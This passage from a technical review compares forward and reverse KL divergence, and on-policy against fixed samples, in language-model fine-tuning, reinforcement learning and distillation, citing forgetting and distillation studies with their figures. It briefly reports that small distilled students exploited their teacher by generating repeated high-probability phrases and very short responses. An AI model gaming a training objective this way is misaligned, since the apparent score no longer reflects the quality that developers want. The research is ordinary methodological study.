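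### Two peaks and an incomplete target

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task and "drop" is the average fall on the others, both in percentage points. The supervised runs trained on answers from a larger model.

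| Trained task | Supervised: gain | Drop | REINFORCE: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Supervised training on the arithmetic puzzle also damaged the model's ordinary conversation. Its chat responses beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, in none after supervised training, and in 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

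Chen and colleagues ask why a mode-seeking method such as reverse KL should cause less forgetting, since mode-seeking suggests abandoning old behaviour. They simulate a case in which the ideal policy has a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL did cause less forgetting. By the time the policy had learned the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks of its own, reverse KL caused less forgetting. It moved the smaller peak to its new position and left the larger one almost untouched, while under forward KL the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap.

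However, the simulation varies the source of the samples as well as the direction. The samples for forward KL came only from the new peak. The policy's smaller peak began with 25% of the probability but accounted for nearly all of these samples, so training pushed its weight up with a strength of about 0.75 and reduced the old peak's weight. If the samples had come from the whole target, three quarters would have come from the old peak and the push would have been close to zero. The simulation is therefore a fair picture of fine-tuning on a new task alone, but it is not evidence against a supervised anchor whose corpus includes the old behaviour. The policy trained with reverse KL also forgot when the new peak lay far from its starting point.

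The experiments on real models separate the causes better. Removing GRPO's KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.05, hardly changed the balance between gains on the target task and drops on other tasks, except for instruction-tuned Llama models. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison with other answers in the group, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy's own samples protect its other abilities. Lambert similarly explains the result by the distribution each method samples from.

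### How fresh the samples have to be

The samples also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues collected up to five correct answers per question from the starting model, then used them for supervised training. The table compares this method with the others for two small models trained on general knowledge. KL is the forward KL from the starting model, in nats.

| Training | Llama 1B: drop | Llama 1B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: drop | Qwen 1.5B: KL |
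|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's right answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Larger model's answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Training on the starting model's answers caused slightly more forgetting than training on another model's answers, although it moved the policy less. This weakens the case for the rule proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues. Across these small-model runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because the runs pool tasks with very different scales. On the arithmetic puzzle, GRPO moved the Qwen model by 34.9 nats but lowered its score on other tasks by only 0.9 points.

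The result is also surprising because the starting model's right answers follow the same distribution as the ideal labels in the digit experiment, which caused the least forgetting. One plausible reason is that the sample is small. A digit has only ten possible labels, but five texts cover a tiny part of what a language model might write, and training on them repeatedly can make the model memorise them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

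Chen and colleagues also collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The policy then forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised training. Exact on-policy sampling is therefore unnecessary, at least for accuracy on other tasks. Stored answers can still be useful as an anchor. Li and colleagues gave theirs a small weight alongside a reward, rather than training on them alone.

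### Distillation in 2023

In distillation, a student model is trained to copy a teacher. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token after any prefix, wherever the prefix came from, so a developer can vary the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the samples independently.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed both the direction and the source of the samples. The usual method minimised forward KL on fixed texts, but they argued that a small student can't cover everything a large teacher might write, and that trying to do so makes it produce text the teacher would not. They instead used policy gradients to minimise reverse KL on the student's own responses. When they distilled a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a 7-billion-parameter one, GPT-4 gave the student's responses 76.4% of the score it gave to human reference answers, compared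 with 73.7% when the student was trained with forward KL on the dataset's texts.

Small students, though, exploited the teacher by producing repeated phrases to which it gave high probability, and the objective also favoured very short responses. Gu and colleagues therefore drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, and corrected for length. A score for overlap with reference answers fell from 27.4 to 22.3 without the mixture, and to 17.4 without the length correction. They also added a supervised loss on pretraining text, as InstructGPT's developers had.

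Gu and colleagues' evidence on variety is limited. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 99.0%, compared with 99.5% after supervised training, but this does not measure how much responses to the same prompt differ. They argue that many applications need only one correct response.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, varied the two factors separately in a method called generalised knowledge distillation. Their objective is

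(1 − λ) × average divergence on fixed texts + λ × average divergence on the student's texts,

where λ sets the share of student samples. They tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 with forward KL, reverse KL and three versions of Jensen–Shannon. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary at each position, and the gradient ignores the effect of the student's choices on later prefixes, which makes training more stable. The students were T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion.

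| Task | Effect of the source | Effect of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Student's texts, alone or mixed in, beat fixed texts | Small if the student always picks its likeliest word; divergences nearer reverse KL do better under random sampling |
| English to German | Student's texts alone did best | Jensen–Shannon did best, by less with a larger student |
| School mathematics | Student's texts alone did best | Forward KL did well, and so did reverse KL, especially on fixed texts |
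| Following many kinds of instruction | Student's texts with reverse KL beat the standard methods | Reverse KL did much better than forward KL |

Using the student's own texts helped more consistently than using any particular divergence. Even when all samples came from the student, summaries of the same article became more alike as the divergence moved from forward to reverse KL. Less random sampling also reduced variety, and it narrowed the differences in quality between the divergences.

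### Whether the directions end in the same place

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, disputed the usual explanation of these differences. They argue that neither mode-seeking nor its opposite appears when one language model learns from another, and that the two directions converge to the same result. This agrees with the earlier point that the directions give different results only when a model cannot fit its target. According to *ToDi* (2025), Wu and colleagues observed that early in training, forward KL mainly fits the most likely tokens (the head of the distribution), while reverse KL fits the unlikely ones (the tail). They therefore combined the two.

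The gradients given at the start explain why reverse KL fits the tail, even though it is said to ignore rare options. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Forward KL pushes the rarest token down with a strength of 0.10, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.39. Reverse KL is thus good at removing excess probability from the tail, but not at restoring missing probability. *ToDi* therefore adjusts the mix of the two for each token, favouring forward KL where the student's probability is too low and reverse KL where it is too high.

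Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, accept that the two directions have the same optimum in theory but doubt that students reach it. In a small simulation, both directions led to similar solutions with 1,000 possible tokens, but with 50,000, reverse KL brought the student much closer to the teacher after the same amount of training. They suggest that forward KL spreads training over thousands of unlikely tokens, which a small student cannot match anyway.

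They also identify a cost. At any position, let m be the target token and D the reverse KL between student and teacher over all the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

KL(student || teacher) = KL over "m or not m" + (1 − q_m) D,

where q_m is the student's probability for m. The student can reduce the last term by matching the other tokens or simply by raising q_m. If it cannot improve D, setting the gradient to zero shows that the student's odds for m end up e^D times the teacher's. With D = 0.5, a teacher that gives the target 60% produces a student that gives it 71%.

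The measured effects at least partly fit this account. Average confidence was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, the latter higher than the teacher's. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.755 with forward KL to 0.600 with reverse KL, but Self-BLEU was almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.34. Luong and colleagues replace the factor 1 − q_m with a constant, so raising q_m no longer hides a poor match elsewhere. They report a better balance of quality and variety than with either KL.

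The extra variety under forward KL is not always useful. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds, in a simplified model of language, that forward KL raises the student's entropy above the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains. If the teacher's entropy is 2.0 nats and the remaining divergence is 0.3 nats, the student's entropy is 2.3 nats, and the extra 0.3 measures what the student failed to learn. Reverse KL lowers entropy at first, but entropy suddenly rises when the teacher becomes too hard to imitate. Mixtures of the two change entropy smoothly early in training but abruptly at convergence, so a developer cannot rely on an equal mixture to give an entropy halfway between the two.

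The measure of success can also favour one direction. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats per token with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, and the paper recommends forward KL. But cross-entropy on data is forward KL plus a constant, so this measure favours the method that optimises it directly.

Developers no longer use forward KL only with fixed texts. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) notes that recent on-policy methods often apply forward KL at each token of text the student generates. The student then trains on text that contains its own mistakes, and the loss still raises the probability of any token to which the student assigns less probability than the teacher does.

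### The evidence by direction and source

The table groups the main results by the direction of each update and by who wrote the texts. It omits GRPO's reward gradient because it doesn't belong to one direction.

| Texts from | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Heavy forgetting when the data cover only a new task (Shenfeld and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | Good results in school mathematics (Agarwal and colleagues) |
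| The model in training, or a recent copy | Little forgetting when it learns from its own right answers (Shenfeld and colleagues; Chen and colleagues); good results in school mathematics (Agarwal and colleagues) | Best at following instructions, but less varied summaries (Agarwal and colleagues); better responses than standard distillation, but repetition without safeguards (Gu and colleagues) |

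In the studies that varied the source of the samples, using the model's own texts usually helped, whether the studies measured forgetting or the quality of a model trained to copy another. The effect of the direction of the KL divergence depended on the task and was clearest in the model's confidence and the variety of its outputs. None of these experiments measured whether words kept their meanings.

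Sullivan and Koller describe language drift as a model forgetting how to write like a person. Their reward-trained Llama and Gemma models wrote less legible reasoning than the supervised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if drift behaved like the forgetting measured in the other two studies. The results probably differ because those studies tested models on tasks outside the training data, whereas Sullivan and Koller examined reasoning on the task that earned the reward. Sullivan and Koller also used human solutions for supervised training, while most of the supervised data in the other two studies came from language models.

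### From a teacher to a reward

A teacher provides a target probability for every possible next token. A reward is a single number for an answer the policy has already written, so it provides no information about good answers the policy never tries. Distillation results therefore do not transfer to training on a reward.

They transfer better to the anchor, since the frozen reference model gives a probability for every token, as a teacher does. Forward KL, summed over the vocabulary on text the policy samples, could then raise the probability of forms that the policy has nearly stopped using. The repetition that Gu and colleagues saw could also occur with such anchors, because a language model may assign a fairly high probability to a repeated phrase once the repetition has begun.

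In distillation, a small student starts far from its teacher and may be unable to match it, but a policy trained by reinforcement starts as a copy of its reference model. The argument that reverse KL suits a student with limited capacity is therefore little reason to prefer reverse KL as an anchor.

Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward to train a T5 summariser. The reward favoured statements that follow from the article. The anchor, a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence close to reverse KL, was computed on the student's own summaries and pulled the student towards a teacher 12 times its size. A stronger anchor brought the summaries closer to human ones but reduced the gain in factual consistency. The student's summaries were closer to human ones than those from an earlier method that anchored the student to its own starting point. They were also more consistent with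 the articles than the teacher's. This supports anchoring to a better model, but the experiment did not compare directions in this setting.

Human text is harder to use in this way because a corpus records what people wrote after other people's words. It doesn't give the probabilities of what a person would write after the policy's unfinished reasoning. Forward KL from human language can therefore be estimated only on fixed texts, unless people continue the policy's drafts or a model trained on human text stands in for them. That model could assign a probability to every token, but it would also pass on its own departures from human usage.
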